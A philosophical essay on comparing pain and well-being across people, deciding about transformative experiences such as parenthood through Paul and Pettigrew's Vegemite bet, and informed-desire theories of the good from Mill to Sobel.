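Harsanyi thought she could discover more than that. Someone deciding which friend would most enjoy a spare ticket to a Mozart concert usually has some idea of the answer. Harsanyi's *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods* describes how to make such comparisons properly. The colleague should imagine having the kidney stone with Ben's attitudes and tastes rather than his own, then imagine having the burn with Ann's, and ask which he would prefer. Harsanyi compares him to a historian with strong political opinions, who can remove much of his bias by trying, though not all of it.

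Harsanyi supposes that a single function, V(A, R), gives the utility of anyone in circumstances A with psychological characteristics R. A and R capture all the differences between Ann and Ben, so V is the same for both. Someone who knew the psychological laws behind V could calculate who would benefit more. Since people know so little about these laws, they have to use their imagination to estimate, and they often get it wrong, especially about people from very different backgrounds. But Harsanyi maintains that a comparison can be mistaken and still be meaningful. He is less confident about unusual pleasures. If a group of people claim to get intense enjoyment from abstract art that he doesn't enjoy, he may have no way of telling whether they are deceiving themselves.

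The doctor is in the opposite position from Harsanyi's ordinary observer, because she knows the laws but can't imagine the pain. Mongin (2001), in *The Impartial Observer Theorem of Social Ethics*, points out that someone who knew what causes people's preferences could deduce what she would prefer in their place without entering their state of mind. That seems to make the doctor an ideal observer even though she has never felt pain. But Mongin doubts that ideal observers would agree. Adapting a fable by La Fontaine, he imagines a rich, worried banker who would rather be a poor, cheerful shoemaker, while the shoemaker would rather be the banker. Each may understand both lives perfectly, but they may still weigh one man's gains against another's differently, and complete psychological knowledge won't show which weighting is right.

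Harsanyi argued in 1977 that observers with the same knowledge must agree, because the same psychological laws hold for everyone. According to Broome, this confuses what causes a preference with what the preference is for. Even if R includes everything that makes the banker prefer the shoemaker's life, the shoemaker need not prefer it too. Broome (1998), in *Extended preferences*, concludes that if preferences were the only source of information about well-being, nobody could compare one person's well-being with another's. He considers this absurd, so he rejects the assumption that preferences are the only source.

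### Whether having felt pain supplies the unit

If we can't tell from preferences how strongly one person feels compared with another, the colleague can't tell from his own experience alone either. Suppose he has had both a burn and a kidney stone, and knows from feeling them that the stone was twice as bad. If Ben feels everything ten times as strongly as he does, Ben's stone would still be twice as bad as Ben's burn. To compare his own stone with Ben's, the colleague has to assume that they are about equally sensitive. This is often reasonable, but he didn't learn it by having a kidney stone, and the doctor can assume it too.

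Under Harsanyi's method, he has to imagine Ben's pain, so he has to decide how strong to make it. He might make it stronger because Ben is sweating and can't keep still, but then he is relying on evidence that the doctor also has. To make it as strong as Ben's pain really is, he would have to know the answer already. Imagination could still help him notice something he had overlooked, such as how frightening it is not to know when the next spasm will come. But once he has taken everything he knows about Ben into account, he can't find out how strong the pain is by imagining it more vividly.

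Adler (2014), in *Extended preferences and interpersonal comparisons*, objects that the colleague can't fully imagine being Ben if Ben has traits the colleague couldn't acquire without becoming someone else. Adler suggests that an observer should rely on sympathy, meaning care and concern for Ben, and accepts that sympathetic observers may disagree. Sympathy makes the comparison easier to understand, but it doesn't supply a unit for measuring feelings, because someone can care equally about two patients without knowing which is suffering more.

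First-hand experience would be more useful if one person could feel both pains. If a machine could put the colleague's brain into Ann's state for a minute and then into Ben's, he could say which was worse, as he can compare his own burn with his own stone. He would still have to trust his memory and assume that each pain felt the same to him as it did to the patient. He could also tell the doctor the result, so she wouldn't have to use the machine herself. Without such a machine, he can compare only his own pains, and suffering more of them wouldn't tell him how they compare with Ann's or Ben's.

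### Scales that need no first-hand feeling

The simplest way to get a common unit is to score each person's worst outcome 0 and their best 1, and compare the gains in between. Multiplying Ben's numbers by ten no longer makes any difference, because the rule shrinks them again. But the result depends on which outcomes count as worst and best, and on what else people care about. If the worst is death and the best is a night with the dose, the dose's value to each patient equals the highest risk of death they would accept to get it. Ben would accept five times the risk Ann would, so he seems to benefit five times as much, but Ann's children may be the only reason for the difference.

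*Geometry on the Utility Space* (2015) warns against this kind of inference. It puts each voter's utilities for three candidates into a standard form, in which one voter gives the third candidate −0.79 and another gives him −0.71. That doesn't mean the first voter dislikes him more. The problem is worse for Chalmers's Vulcans, who have goals but no good or bad feelings. A rule that gives everyone's preferences the same range would give a Vulcan's preferences about theorems as wide a range as those of a human who has been in agony. Such a rule can't measure feelings, though someone might defend it as a fair way to count preferences.

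Another method counts the smallest differences that people can notice. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (2024) describes a 1956 model by Luce in which a person states a preference for one thing over another only if its utility is higher by more than some threshold. If the doctor sets that threshold to 1 for everyone, she has a common unit. If Ann can distinguish eight steps between untreated pain and relief, and Ben can distinguish six, Ann would benefit more by this measure. The nineteenth-century economist Francis Edgeworth proposed a similar unit for happiness, and Ng defends it as an aid to comparing people in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*.

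People can notice a difference between two states without finding either one better. *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (2017) makes this point about damaged photographs. Viewers can easily tell a blurred picture from a grainy one without thinking that either is much worse. Pain can likewise change from throbbing to stabbing and remain equally unpleasant. Ng can avoid this problem because he counts steps in happiness, not in sensation. But it is unclear why the smallest step Ann notices should matter as much as the smallest step Ben notices. If a drug made Ben less attentive to small changes but left his pain just as bad, he might notice three steps instead of six. The doctor would then have to conclude that relieving his pain did half as much good.

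She might do better to compare their heart rates, grimaces or activity in the parts of the brain that respond to pain. Some of these are poor measures. A beta blocker, for example, slows the heart without relieving pain. A brain scan may be more reliable, but researchers have to check it against what people report, and each person reports pain on their own scale. If Ann's brain activity doubles whenever her pain rating goes from 4 to 8, it is good evidence of changes in her own pain, but it doesn't show that Ben, with twice her activity, is in twice as much pain.

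But unlike the other methods, brain scans could help the doctor find the matching situations that Harsanyi's argument requires. This depends on the assumption that two people whose brains are in exactly the same state feel exactly the same. If Ann and Ben had once been in the same painless state and once in the same painful one, the doctor could treat the difference between those states as equal for both and use it to convert all their other ratings to a common scale. No choice or scan could prove the assumption, but she wouldn't need to have felt anything herself. In practice no two brains are ever in exactly the same state, so she could only give a range for how many of Ann's units one of Ben's was worth.

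A rough exchange rate between two people's feelings can be enough to make a decision. *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (Pivato, 2010) models such comparisons as an incomplete ordering, in which some states are clearly better than others and some pairs are unranked. Suppose that one of Ben's original units is worth k of Ann's, and the evidence shows only that k is between 0.6 and 2. Ben gains 3k from the dose and Ann gains 4, so he should get it if k is more than 4/3, but the doctor can't tell whether it is. Suppose the doctor also has the weaker tablet for whoever misses out. Giving Ben the dose and Ann the tablet does 3k + 3 units of good, and the reverse does k + 4. The first is better whenever k is more than 0.5, and the evidence already shows that it is, so the doctor can decide.

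### Knowing what the scale measures

A nightclub inspector who had been deaf from birth could use a sound meter to find out which of two clubs was louder, and by how much, and order the right one to turn the music down. A doctor with a good estimate of k could likewise give the dose to the right patient. Yet in a sense neither would know what she had measured. The inspector knows loudness as whatever makes the needle move and the neighbours complain, and the doctor knows unpleasantness as whatever people report, avoid and take painkillers for.

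Her colleague also knows it in another way, which could help him judge whether a proposed scale measures the right thing. If a brain signal rises sharply while he is enjoying a hot sauna, he can tell at once that it tracks the intensity of a sensation rather than its unpleasantness. The doctor could learn the same thing by asking several people in saunas. But when she concluded that Ben's pain was worse than Ann's, she would be relying on other people's experience of unpleasantness to give "worse" its meaning. If fully understanding that word requires having felt something unpleasant, she could compare the two pains correctly without fully understanding what "worse" means.

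## Choosing an experience one has never had

When the doctor considers taking the cure for her own insensitivity to pain, she has to judge how bad a headache would be without ever having had one, though she doesn't have to compare two people. In a 2014 book, the philosopher L. A. Paul argued that people often face choices like this and can't make them rationally in the usual way.

Paul calls an experience epistemically transformative if it teaches someone what it is like and she couldn't have learned this any other way. It is personally transformative if it changes what she cares about most. A first taste of Vegemite teaches someone a flavour without changing her values. Becoming a parent, Paul's main example, may change her values as well. The doctor's first pain would teach her what pain is like, and a life that includes pain might also change what she cares about.

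### From an unknown feeling to an unknown utility

In expected utility theory, a person multiplies the value of each outcome an option could lead to by its probability, adds up the results and picks the option with the highest total. Villiger (2024), in *Transformative Experience*, explains why Paul thinks this procedure fails when an outcome involves a new kind of experience. Part of an outcome's value comes from what it is like to live through it, which Paul calls its subjective value. A person has to imagine living through the outcome to find this value, and she can't do so if she has never experienced anything of that kind. She therefore doesn't know the outcome's full value, and can't work out the expected value of any option that might lead to it. If the doctor can't put a value on life after the cure, she has no rational basis for accepting or refusing it. David Sobel and Connie Rosati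 had noticed in the 1990s that new experiences can change how much a fact matters to someone, but Paul turned this into a problem for decision theory.

The doctor knows some reasons for taking the cure, such as that it would protect her joints. Several philosophers think such reasons are often enough to decide by. Paul replies that the unknown feeling might be good or bad enough to outweigh everything else. That possibility alone doesn't rule out a rational choice. People can rationally cross a road, even though being hit by a car would outweigh any reason for crossing, because they have some idea how likely an accident is. Paul's argument therefore also requires that the doctor can't reasonably estimate how likely the feeling is to outweigh everything else.

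Paul's argument also depends on what a utility is. Economists define utilities as only a summary of a person's preferences, so if the doctor prefers to take the cure, she already has a utility for it. Pettigrew (2017), in *Transformative experience and the knowledge norms for action*, points out that Paul's argument works only if utilities are real attitudes that explain people's preferences and a rational person has to reason from them. He imagines someone who takes an umbrella because Mary Poppins would have. If taking it also happens to maximise his expected utility, he has made a rational choice for a bad reason. The doctor could make a good choice by luck in the same way. But she is still trying to form a preference, and the economists' definition doesn't help her do that, because it allows any consistent preference.

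### The Vegemite bet

Richard Pettigrew, in *Transformative experience and decision theory*, answers Paul by treating his own tastes as one more thing he is uncertain about. In his example, he has never eaten Vegemite, and someone offers him a coin bet in which he gets toast with Vegemite on heads and loses £1 on tails. He knows how much he minds losing a pound, but he doesn't know what the toast is worth to him.

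The bet has two possible states, heads and tails, which Pettigrew divides further according to the utility functions he might turn out to have (u1, u2 and so on). One state is now "heads, and my utility function is u1", and another is "heads, and my utility function is u2". The value of an act A in the state "S, and my utility function is ui" is whatever ui assigns to doing A in S. To get the expected utility of A, he multiplies each of these values by the probability of its state and adds the results. He can do this without knowing what Vegemite tastes like, because the possible utilities are only numbers, and he can look for evidence about which is correct as he would with any other fact.

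Suppose there are two possibilities, u1, on which he likes Vegemite and the toast is worth 10, and u2, on which he dislikes it and the toast, which he would have to eat, is worth −5. Losing the pound is worth −1 either way. From what he has heard, he thinks there is a 0.7 chance that he will like Vegemite, so the toast has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 5 = 5.5. The bet gives him an even chance of getting the toast or losing the pound, so its expected value is 0.5 × 5.5 − 0.5 × 1 = 2.25. Refusing is worth 0, so he should accept.

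Now suppose he can first have a free taste that will tell him for certain whether he would like the toast. If he likes it, the bet is worth half of 10 minus half of 1, or 4.5, and he accepts. If he dislikes it, the bet is worth −3, so he refuses and gets 0. Before tasting, his expected value is 0.7 × 4.5, or 3.15. This is 0.9 more than without the taste, because he avoids a bet worth −3 in the three cases out of ten where he dislikes the toast.

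As with the doctor's hot pan, tasting first is worth nothing to the decision if it can't change his choice. If toast he disliked were still worth 2, perhaps because he was hungry, the bet would be worth 0.5 even in the bad case. He would then accept the bet whether or not he liked the taste, although by tasting first he would still learn what Vegemite was like.

Suppose that instead of tasting Vegemite, he hears from his sister, who has always been right about which foods he will like. She tells him only whether he will like it, not how it tastes. If she says yes, he accepts a bet worth 4.5, and if she says no, he refuses. Her report is worth 0.9, exactly as much as the taste, so he loses nothing in this bet by not knowing what Vegemite tastes like.

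### The value of being told

In 1967, the statistician I. J. Good proved that getting free information before a choice can't lower the choice's expected value. Someone who learns the answer to a question first can pick the best option for that answer, so she expects the average of those best values, whereas if she chooses now, she can expect only the highest average value that any single option offers. Learning first can't be worse on average, because she could always ignore the answer. It is better only if at least one possible answer would make her current choice worse than an alternative. His proof also assumes that she revises her probabilities in the standard way and that learning doesn't change what she values.

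The formula includes the possible answers, their probabilities and the values of the options, but not how the answer arrives. A taste and a report therefore have the same value if they distinguish the same possibilities equally well. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa make a similar point with a mystery box. Everyone who looks inside has a good experience that they can't describe. Someone who knows this can rationally decide to look, even if she has no idea what the experience will be like.

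Real reports are rarely as reliable as the sister's, and their value falls quickly as reliability drops. Suppose that a friend's verdict is right 80 per cent of the time, whether or not Pettigrew would like the food. After a "no", there is still about a 37 per cent chance that he would like Vegemite, and the bet is worth about −0.24. Refusing it avoids only a small expected loss, so the friend's advice is worth 0.09 to him, a tenth of what the sister's was worth. If the friend were right only 75 per cent of the time, Pettigrew should bet even after a "no", so the advice would be worth nothing. A taste could easily be more useful than the friend's advice because it is more accurate. But a taste can mislead too, since many people who dislike their first olive later come to like olives.

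Tasting Vegemite once can also inform many decisions. With the abilities that Lewis described, Pettigrew could then imagine it with cheese or in a stew, whereas the sister's "yes" settled only one bet and he would have to ask her again about the stew. But if she were always there to answer, tasting it himself would be no better than asking her.

### Making the choice one's own

In *Reply to Symposiasts*, Paul (2019) grants that expert advice can supply the missing value, but says it leaves out what the experience is like. An expert could tell a blind man that green would be his favourite colour if an operation made him sighted, and he still wouldn't know what seeing green was like. After the operation, he would probably get around less well at first, because he had spent his life learning to do it without sight, and his relationships might change. Paul thinks that knowing what the new life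 was like could help him understand why he was willing to accept these drawbacks.

In her book, Paul framed the objection in terms of authenticity. She says people want to make major decisions from their own point of view, by considering what matters to them. If someone instead uses statistics about strangers to predict his own utilities, she argues, he becomes alienated from his decision and leaves his future to "Big Data or Big Morality".

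Pettigrew replies that using other people as evidence is different from deferring to them. Suppose he reads that 70 per cent of a large random sample put a high value on being a parent, and so thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that he would too. He then learns that everyone in the sample has drastically different values from his in every other part of life. He would drop the 70 per cent figure, because the sample is now weak evidence about him. If he had been deferring to the majority, he would have had no reason to drop it.

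Pettigrew is right that his method uses the blind man's own values, even though the man has to estimate them. But that doesn't give the man the understanding that Paul thinks he lacks. The doctor might learn from a perfect report that she would value life after the cure at 5 units more than her present life. She would then know which option was better for her, but she would still have her first migraine without having known what she was agreeing to. Villiger notes that even if someone miraculously knew an outcome's subjective value, Paul would not count their choice as authentic unless they had imagined the outcome for themselves. Authenticity is therefore an additional requirement, and meeting it need not lead to a better outcome.

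People seem to care about that demand. The encyclopedia describes a study in which Oktar and Lombrozo (2022) asked people about choices such as one between two romantic partners, where a reliable method of deliberation favoured one partner and intuition favoured the other. The participants leaned strongly towards intuition, and they tended to favour it more when they thought a choice involved authenticity. This suggests that many people would feel uneasy about choosing a partner from a table of figures, but it doesn't show that doing so would be irrational. The objection also has much less force when someone decides for another person. If the doctor is choosing a treatment for an unconscious patient, she should try to act on his values, and it matters little whether the choice expresses hers.

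Paul proposes choosing a new experience for the sake of discovering it. On this view, the doctor should ask whether she wants to find out what pain is like and who she would become, even if the discovery is unpleasant. If Pettigrew wants to know the flavour of Vegemite for its own sake, tasting it gives him something that his sister's report can't, and he should add the value of that discovery to the 0.9. But Villiger raises several objections. If an unknown feeling can outweigh every known benefit, Paul has to explain why it can't also outweigh the value of discovery. Wanting to discover something also doesn't help someone choose between two experiences that are both new to her.

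### Whether statistics can give someone a reason

Sarah Moss defends Paul's conclusion in a different way. She holds that a degree of confidence can count as knowledge, and that only knowledge can give someone a reason to act. Two people might both think that a coin has a 60 per cent chance of landing heads, one from measuring its bias and the other from trusting an expert who secretly made the number up. Moss would say that only the first knows how likely heads is.

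Statistics about strangers often fall short of this standard. The encyclopedia illustrates her point with childbirth. Suppose half of all women who give birth describe the experience as miraculous, but only a tenth of those who decline an epidural do. A woman who might decline an epidural doesn't know that she has a 50 per cent chance of finding the birth miraculous. A parent-to-be belongs to many such groups, and usually can't rule out that one of them has quite different odds. According to Moss, this matters when the stakes are high, so someone may use a survey to choose between Vegemite and Marmite but not to decide whether to have a child.

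Pettigrew objects that this problem has little to do with new experiences. A treatment might cure 98 per cent of the patients in a trial and make the other 2 per cent much worse. A doctor using those figures can't rule out that her patient belongs to a group with worse odds, even though her decision doesn't depend on an unknown feeling. If Moss is right, the problem affects ordinary medical decisions as much as the decision to become a parent.

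He also thinks that a person can deal with the doubt about groups by including it in the calculation. In his example, 10 per cent of parents value being a parent at 10, 60 per cent at 3 and 30 per cent at −12. Someone who adopted these figures would give parenthood an expected value of −0.8 and decide against it if remaining childless is worth 0. But suppose this person loves looking after their nieces and thinks that this might matter. They consider it equally likely that the percentages among parents like them are the same or that they are 20, 70 and 10. The second set gives an expected value of 2.9, and averaging the two expected values gives 1.05, so they should now decide in favour.

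Moss could reply that his new probabilities are justified but still don't amount to knowledge, because he may have missed a trait that matters. Pettigrew thinks this standard is too high. Nobody knows all the causes of rain, so by the same reasoning nobody would know that rain was at least 50 per cent likely when something important depended on it. He adds that knowledge isn't always the right aim, because a justified belief that rain is at least 90 per cent likely may be more useful than knowing that it is at least 50 per cent likely. This seems the better view of medical decisions, since a surgeon who acted only on probabilities that amounted to knowledge would hardly ever operate, and her patients would be no safer.

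### Possibilities nobody has listed

Pettigrew's method and Good's theorem both start from a list of possibilities, but a person may discover outcomes that were never on her list. Villiger reports that Steele and Stefánsson (2022) treat transformative experiences as one instance of this wider problem, which decision theorists call awareness growth. If something has never occurred to the doctor, she can't have given it a probability or worked out what learning about it would be worth.

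Words can often fill such a gap. Nomy Arpaly remarks that most people have never considered that if a giraffe drank coffee, the coffee would be cold by the time it reached the stomach. They can understand this once someone mentions it, without having had the experience. The doctor has considered every such detail about pain, because her functional knowledge is complete. She can't conceive of the feeling itself, but she can list "a feeling worth −5 to me" and "a feeling worth −50 to me" as separate possibilities. Her list of values can be complete even though she can't describe what has those values. *A rational route to transformative decisions* (2021) adds that some facts hold for experiences of every kind, so a person always knows at least the general shape of the range of possible utilities.

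Awareness is a more serious problem when an experience gives someone new aims. A woman who takes up climbing for exercise may find that she wants to spend every winter in the mountains, a life she hadn't considered when she joined the gym. She could have assigned some probability to "something I haven't thought of" and used earlier surprises to guess how good or bad it might be, but that guess would be weak evidence. A report from another climber wouldn't necessarily have prepared her for her own new plans either.

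Someone might respond to all this by avoiding unfamiliar things, and she would not obviously be irrational. On the figures above, a person who refuses the Vegemite bet gives up 2.25 units. Isaac Levi's decision theory can make sense of her refusal because it allows utilities to be indeterminate. She may assign the toast a range of values, say from −5 to 10, with no reason to prefer one number in it to another. The bet is then worth anything from −3 to 4.5. Accepting is best on some of these values and refusing is best on others, so Levi's theory permits either. She may then choose the option whose worst result is less bad, which is to refuse.

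This differs from a general dislike of risk. She might happily bet on a jar that probably contained honey, which she knew to be worth 10 to her, but might contain something she knew to be worth −5. The defence is strongest when she has no idea how people like her react to Vegemite. Once she has a good survey of people who share her tastes, ignoring it is harder to justify. If the reliable sister tells her that the toast will be worth 10, its value is no longer indeterminate, and she can accept the bet without tasting it first.

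### Building on familiar experiences

Amy Kind rejects Paul's premise that people can't imagine what they have never experienced. She thinks imagining a new experience is harder than imagining a familiar one, but not different in kind. In the encyclopedia's account of her view, someone with a good enough imagination could start from an evening of babysitting and gradually scale it up until she had a fair idea of parenthood. Elizabeth Harman argues that a person who has cared for a much younger sibling already has some evidence of what being a parent is like. Paul replies that if the earlier experience was similar enough, that person has already been transformed, and having her first child won't be transformative in the relevant sense. This reply preserves the premise but limits it to first-time parents whose earlier lives were different enough from parenthood.

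Paul also doubts that imagination can take people as far as Kind hopes. She imagines someone telling a Vietnam veteran that they know what the war was like because they have seen a graphic film. The veteran would probably disagree, and Paul suspects that the speaker would sense that something was missing. But most decisions require knowing much less than everything about combat. A man deciding whether to enlist might need to know only whether combat would be bad enough to outweigh the pay.

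Villiger describes a meta-analysis by Mathony and Messerli (2022) in which people's predictions of their own feelings were no worse for transformative outcomes than for familiar ones. This counts against the idea that people's predictions become useless when they face something new. However, people may still be poor at predicting both. In some experiments, they predicted their own reactions better from a stranger's report than from imagination.

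Kind's method would help the doctor's colleague imagine a migraine, because he has had ordinary headaches. The doctor has never felt anything bad, so she has no similar experience to start from. Reports are therefore a better source for her than imagination, from which she can learn almost nothing.

### When a report is not enough

A report can replace experience in a decision if it is accurate about the person choosing and she can compare the reported value with things she already knows. In *AI-assisted rational decision-making*, Villiger (2026) argues that reports about transformative experiences don't meet these conditions. He concludes that even an AI system that drew correct conclusions from whatever data exist would lack the data it needed for these choices.

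Part of Villiger's argument is the problem the doctor had in comparing Ann with Ben. If a parent says that having a child was worth 40 to her, nobody else can interpret the number unless their scale can be matched to hers at two points, and he thinks nobody has such points. Ratings in words, from "extremely unliked" to "extremely liked", are easier to understand but less precise, since the gaps between them may not be equal.

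This is a good objection to using other people's numbers, but some decisions don't need numbers. The Vegemite bet is worth taking whenever the toast is worth more than 1, so Pettigrew only needs to know whether he would gladly pay a pound for it once he knew the taste. The sister can tell him that, because he already knows what a pound is worth to him.

Sometimes it is enough to know that an experience will be good on the whole. *Rational transformative decision-making* (Villiger 2023) gives the example of a woman who moved abroad and changed careers because she wanted to, and found that both changes felt good. She now wants a child, and parents tell her that what they wanted also turned out to feel good. She can infer that the expected subjective value of having a child is positive without knowing its size. If the other benefits of having a child are worth at least as much as the total value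 of any alternative, she can rationally go ahead.

In his 2026 paper, Villiger also discusses a proposal by Earp and colleagues (2024) to predict what an incapacitated patient would want from data such as emails and social media posts. A similar system could be used to predict how much a woman would value being a parent. The prediction might be based on the fact that she watches a lot of baby videos and that people who do so tend to enjoy parenthood. Villiger objects that such a prediction is about people like her. The system could rely on patterns in her own life instead, but none of those patterns would be about parenthood, because she has never been a parent. Either way, he says, the system doesn't identify how much she herself would value being a parent.

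That shows that the prediction is indirect, but indirect predictions can be accurate. A forecast of tomorrow's weather also relies on data from other days. Researchers could test whether the baby videos are a good guide by comparing the predictions with what people say after they have had children. Poor predictions would fail for the same reason as the friend who was right only 75 per cent of the time. Even if the predictions were good, Villiger would still object that the chooser remained alienated from her decision, which repeats Paul's complaint about authenticity.

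Gambles may also be a poor way to measure the value of some experiences. *The Value of Risk in Transformative Experience* (Randell, 2023) discusses mountaineers for whom danger is part of what makes a climb worthwhile. Randell argues that measuring utilities by gambles, as the doctor did with Ann and Ben, assumes that chances matter only because of what they might lead to. If a climber values some risks for their own sake, her choices between gambles won't accurately measure how much she values the climb. Utilities worked out this way may therefore mislead someone deciding whether to take up mountaineering.

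An accurate report of an experience may also not be enough to settle a decision when the experience would change what the person wants. Paul supposes that everyone who has had a frontal lobotomy is happy and content afterwards, and that experts correctly predict the same for anyone who has one. Few people would take this as a good reason to have one. They would know how they would feel after the operation, but it would also change the values they used to judge it.

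Pettigrew handles such changes by weighting the utilities a person has at each time in her life and adding them up. Suppose the doctor currently values life after the cure at 4 units less than her present life, but would value it at 6 units more once she had lived with pain. If she weights her present and future values at 0.5 each, the cure is worth 1 unit and she should take it. If she weights them at 0.7 and 0.3, it is worth −1 and she should refuse. Pettigrew sees a case for giving less weight to a future self whose values are very different from one's own, but he worries that this would make people too attached to their current values. The doctor could have a perfect report of how she would feel after the cure and still not know which weights to use.

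## Whether the preferences of those who have had the experience should count for more

If the doctor takes the cure, she will later have lived both with and without pain, whereas today she has lived only without it. That seems to be a reason to trust her later preference over her present hesitation, since she will then know both states. Many philosophers have thought that preferences based on experience of both options have special authority. Health services have to decide whether to give such preferences more weight, because people who live with an illness often rate it as less bad than people who only imagine it do.

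### Mill's competent judges

In *Utilitarianism* (1861), John Stuart Mill proposed that the more desirable of two pleasures is the one that all or almost all people who have experienced both decidedly prefer, leaving aside any feeling that they ought to prefer it. He used this test to argue that intellectual pleasures are better in kind than bodily ones. Mill thought that a fool who disagreed with Socrates about this knew only his own side of the question. He also relied on people who had experienced both of two pains to judge which was more acute, and asked how else anyone could find out.

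By Mill's test, the doctor can't judge whether burns or kidney stones are worse, but she can still count the answers of people who can. If she asks a hundred people who have had both, and ninety say that the stone was worse, she knows the result as well as any of them. The test would only change how she uses her files, because she would give more trust to preferences from people who have had both experiences they are comparing.

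It is harder to say who qualifies as a judge. Socrates may have spent many evenings drinking without ever enjoying one as much as the fool does. Another man may have loved poetry when he was young, taken up gambling, and now prefer it, which seems to make him a counterexample. Mill replied that people like him have usually lost the capacity for the higher pleasure before they choose the lower one. Perhaps some have, but then a judge must still be able to appreciate both pleasures, not just have experienced them. The doctor's later self might fail this condition too. After a year of headaches, she might remember that she used to pick up hot pans without a thought, but not how that carelessness felt.

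### What a person would want if fully informed

Twentieth-century philosophers extended Mill's idea from pairs of pleasures to whole lives. People's desires often change as they learn more, and the change usually looks like an improvement. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, gives the example of a thirsty man who no longer wants to drink from a glass once he learns it contains poison. Ignorance can also prevent a desire from forming. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, imagines that he has no wish to try pineapple but would love it if he tasted it, so eating some would be good for him.

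Richard Brandt and Peter Railton concluded that what is good for a person depends on what she would want if she were fully informed. In Railton's version, it depends on what her fully informed self would want her actual, less informed self to want. This explains how a guidebook to Lisbon can be good for someone who doesn't know the city. Her fully informed self would have no use for one, but could still want her actual self to buy it. On both views, the informed preference makes an option good for the person, which is a stronger claim than that she should do research before a big decision.

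Whether the doctor's preference settles what is best for her depends on what "informed" means. She already knows every scientific fact about life after the cure. If an adviser needs only those facts, she is her own adviser, and whatever she now prefers is best for her. If an adviser must also know what pain is like, her preference has no such authority. Henry Sidgwick, an early source of the theory, took the second view, requiring that the person have a "perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual", of what she would be getting. As Sobel points out, David Lewis required perfect powers of imagination but not knowledge of every fact. Lewis's adviser would have the imagination the doctor lacks, but might know far less neurology.

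David Enoch has asked why anyone who thinks that desires create value should care whether those desires are informed. He compares informing desires to changing a watch's battery, which makes the watch more likely to show the right time. Changing the battery makes sense because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the time were whatever the watch showed, the watch would be right even with a flat battery. Similarly, Enoch argues, improving people's desires makes sense only if the desires are supposed to track a value that was already there. Some philosophers accept that value comes before desire in this way. *Full Information, Well Being, and Reasonable Desires* (Shemmer, 2011) discusses the view of one of them, James Griffin, who held that it is reasonable to desire only what is good.

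Sobel replies that the desires can track what the option would be like, which is not yet a fact about value. To find out which ice cream someone likes best, a careful tester would have her rinse her mouth between flavours and would vary their order. He wants her to respond to the flavours themselves and not to the toothpaste she used that morning, but he needn't believe that any flavour deserves to be liked best. Similarly, if a man longs to keep a lighthouse because he imagines it as peaceful, but would find it desperately lonely, then in one sense he wants something else that he has mistaken for keeping a lighthouse.

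This seems a good answer to Enoch, and it explains why the adviser has to know how things feel. It doesn't follow that the person making the choice has to know. The theory includes experiential knowledge in its definition of the doctor's good, but she can act on a reliable report of the adviser's verdict without that knowledge, provided there is a verdict and somebody can find out what it is.

### Whether anyone could be fully informed

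Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, denied that a fully informed adviser could reach a verdict on which of a person's possible lives is best for them. Such an adviser would have to learn about all those lives, and Sobel argued that no way of learning about them would work.

Suppose first that the adviser learns about each life by reading a complete description of it, including everything the person living it would say about it. Sobel objected that some experiences are revelations. As Villiger quotes him, a person can be vividly aware of all the facts and still have been "dead to the import that we now find in them". A man may know exactly how his drinking affects his family, and readily admit it, before he sees his daughter hide the car keys one evening. He learns hardly any new facts, but he may want different things from then on. An adviser who had only read about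 that evening might go on wanting what he wanted before it.

If the adviser instead lives each life while remembering the earlier ones, her memories change how the later ones feel. Sobel's example is a first kiss. Someone who has had many kisses can't find out what a first kiss would be like for a person who has never kissed anybody. Similarly, an adviser who remembers growing old many times can't live as a nervous nineteen-year-old would. Either she behaves as he would without feeling what he would feel, or she acts on what she knows and lives a different life. The order of the lives also matters, and even ten lives can be lived in 3,628,800 orders. A year in a monastery would feel different after a life in prison than after a life on the stage.

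The adviser could avoid this by forgetting each life before she started the next, so that each first kiss would feel like a first kiss, and recovering all the memories at the end. But she would then have to hold all the lives in mind together, and Sobel doubted that a single consciousness could do that. She must also have some character when she compares them. If she remembers both the monk's contentment and the actor's contempt for monks, she can't simply adopt both attitudes. Her judgment will depend on which of them she now shares, and remembering both doesn't settle which she should share. Giving her the actual person's character doesn't help much, because that person had one character at twenty and will have another at fifty. Two advisers, one based on each, could know the same things and give opposite advice.

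All this rests on a doubt about whether someone without the ordinary limits on experience could still value things as people do. Sobel, quoted in Murphy (1999), said that these limits "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value". People treasure a friendship partly because they will have only a few like it. An adviser who has had thousands may struggle to see why anyone would cross the country for one. She might even think an ordinary life so poor that she would rather her actual self were dead, much as some people say they would rather die than lose their minds.

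### Advisers who know less

Sobel has since become one of the main defenders of the view that value comes from desire. His 2016 collection *From Valuing to Value* reprints the 1994 paper with a more hopeful postscript. According to Bramble's review of the collection, Sobel now suggests that an adviser might compare futures two at a time, without having to take in all of them, or might not need to compare lives at all. If 74 per cent of a person's preferences about her own life are satisfied as she lives it, that figure could measure how well it is going.

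If the adviser compared two lives at a time, she would have less to remember, but she would still have to compare them from the standpoint of some character. Measuring each life by its own preferences removes the need for an adviser, but those preferences may reflect the person's ignorance. A woman who has never left an unhappy household may want only to get through the day without a quarrel, and usually succeed. Bramble asks how preferences about one's actual life can have authority if one knows so little about other lives one might have led. King (2019), in another review of *From Valuing to Value*, notes that the book defends full information as the right ideal but is pessimistic about the chances of specifying it.

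Sobel's argument is less damaging if the adviser is allowed to make mistakes. In *Against utilitarianism*, Gwern reconstructs the argument and concludes that it depends on requiring an infallible judge, which no moral theory could supply. He imagines a bomb that will destroy a planet if a certain computer program ever finishes running. Computer scientists have proved that no method can tell, for every program, whether it will finish, so a utilitarian may be unable to work out whether to approach the bomb. Nobody thinks this refutes utilitarianism.

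But the program will either finish or not, even if no one can tell which. Sobel objects that if what is good for a person is whatever her perfect adviser would want, and no perfect adviser is possible, then there is no comparable fact for an imperfect adviser to be mistaken about.

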